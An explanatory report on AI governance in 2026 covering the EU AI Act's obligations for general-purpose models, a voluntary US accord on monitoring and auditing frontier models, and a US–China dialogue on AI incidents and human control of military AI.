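| US–China dialogue | Warnings about serious incidents | Sharing methods for testing models | Human judgement in military decisions |

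The European Union's rules have the most legal force. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it could pose risks to society as a whole. Its developer must then test the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission but doesn't need its permission to train the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

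The act also has rules for uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU postponed them in 2026. Europe is therefore regulating the models before many of their uses, although much of the act comes from product safety law.

The American government has mostly relied on promises. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out what the companies promised:

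- They will monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- Outside auditors will check it independently.
- A committee of independent board members will read the audits and make sure that managers act on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Illinois has already written audits into law.

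Corporate accounting shows why audits need their own rules. The energy company Enron had an audit committee on its board and an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, yet it hid enormous debts until it collapsed in 2001. Arthur Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress then created a body to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. The White House accord will not achieve much if AI companies can choose lenient auditors and keep the findings private.

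Outside evaluators who work inside a company may see problems that an occasional audit would miss. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The American nuclear regulator similarly keeps resident inspectors at power stations, but those inspectors have legal powers. The evaluators depend on the company's invitation, so Anthropic could redact much of METR's evidence about its research.

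A federal task force began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force will help carry out the accord and develop a way for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Baker Botts adds that the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The administration is thus using the ordinary law on company conduct while rejecting broad new legislation.

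The United States and China took a small step towards arms control in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they were to meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes a separate line for reporting AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side would be able to warn the other promptly and that they expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

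Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. Such arrangements don't require either side to give up a weapon or admit inspectors, so rivals can accept them long before they trust each other. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* also describes how the superpowers reduced risks through reciprocal steps while still competing. A warning is useful only if a government will admit that its own system has gone wrong, which may be hard if the system was secret and military.

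Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not act by itself in major military operations. China's official news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

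This is closer to a rule for people than a limit on weapons, because both armies may use AI as long as a person remains responsible. Neither account defines a major operation or explains how either side would check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but drones that look identical may run different software, and an officer who approves a hundred attacks a minute has no time to judge each one.

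The two governments still treat AI as something to keep from each other. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the trip that they should have no illusions about their differences. He also told CNBC that the United States would restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Such restrictions can be consistent with negotiation, since the superpowers of the 1960s also negotiated over nuclear weapons while keeping their designs secret and building more of them.
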